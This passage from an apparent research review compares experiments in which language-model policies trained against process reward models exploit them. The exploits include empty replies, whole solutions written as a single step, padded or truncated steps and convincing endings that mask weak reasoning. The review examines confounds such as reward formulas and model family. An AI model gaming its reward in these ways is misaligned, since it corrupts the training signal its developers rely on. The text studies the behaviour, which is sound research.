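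The training experiment can't show that the targets caused the difference, because the PRMs also differed in size and in how Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores. For Skywork they used the last score, which lets a policy make up for a weak step with a convincing ending. For Qwen they used the minimum, which makes a harmless sentence hard to outscore whatever the labels mean, as Cheng and colleagues' empty replies had already shown.

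The choice of problems also mattered, because the policy could solve almost none of them at the start and its samples seldom included a correct solution for the PRM to reward. Training then mostly selected among wrong solutions, so even a good PRM would have reinforced little except the more convincing ones. A cleaner test would use PRMs of the same size, combine their scores in the same way and start with problems that the policy sometimes solves.

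### How far the evidence isolates the label source

The label source changes the form of exploitation. The best evidence is the uPRM control, where relabeling the same solutions changed the exploit from empty replies to full solutions written as one step. But the reward formula matters at least as much. With Cheng and colleagues' human-labeled PRM, policies wrote plans when the step rewards were summed and empty replies when the minimum was used. Rahman and colleagues' policies switched between writing too many steps and too few as the formula changed, although the PRM's labels stayed the same.

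The label source also doesn't determine how long a policy trains before it exploits a PRM. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 270 steps before it exploited their human-labeled PRM. In the uPRM experiments, the same policy exploited another PRM trained on PRM800K within 50 iterations, under the same minimum rule. That PRM had a different base model, and the policy's learning rate was twice as high. The learning rate can't fully explain the difference, because both groups used the same rate in their experiments with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, and only Cheng and colleagues' policy remained stable.

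Nearly all the policies also came from the Qwen2.5 family. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier findings that Qwen2.5-Math models improve even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. Some of the accuracy gained before a collapse may therefore have little to do with the PRM. Rahman and colleagues checked for this by rewarding their policy at random, and its accuracy didn't improve. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports no such check for its policies.

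None of these experiments trained policies against rollout, human and judge labels under the same reward formula, or had people count the false steps in the trained policies' solutions that reached the right answer. Correctness labels should discourage a policy from making errors that it later repairs, but these experiments measured final answers and visible collapse, so they can't show whether that happens.
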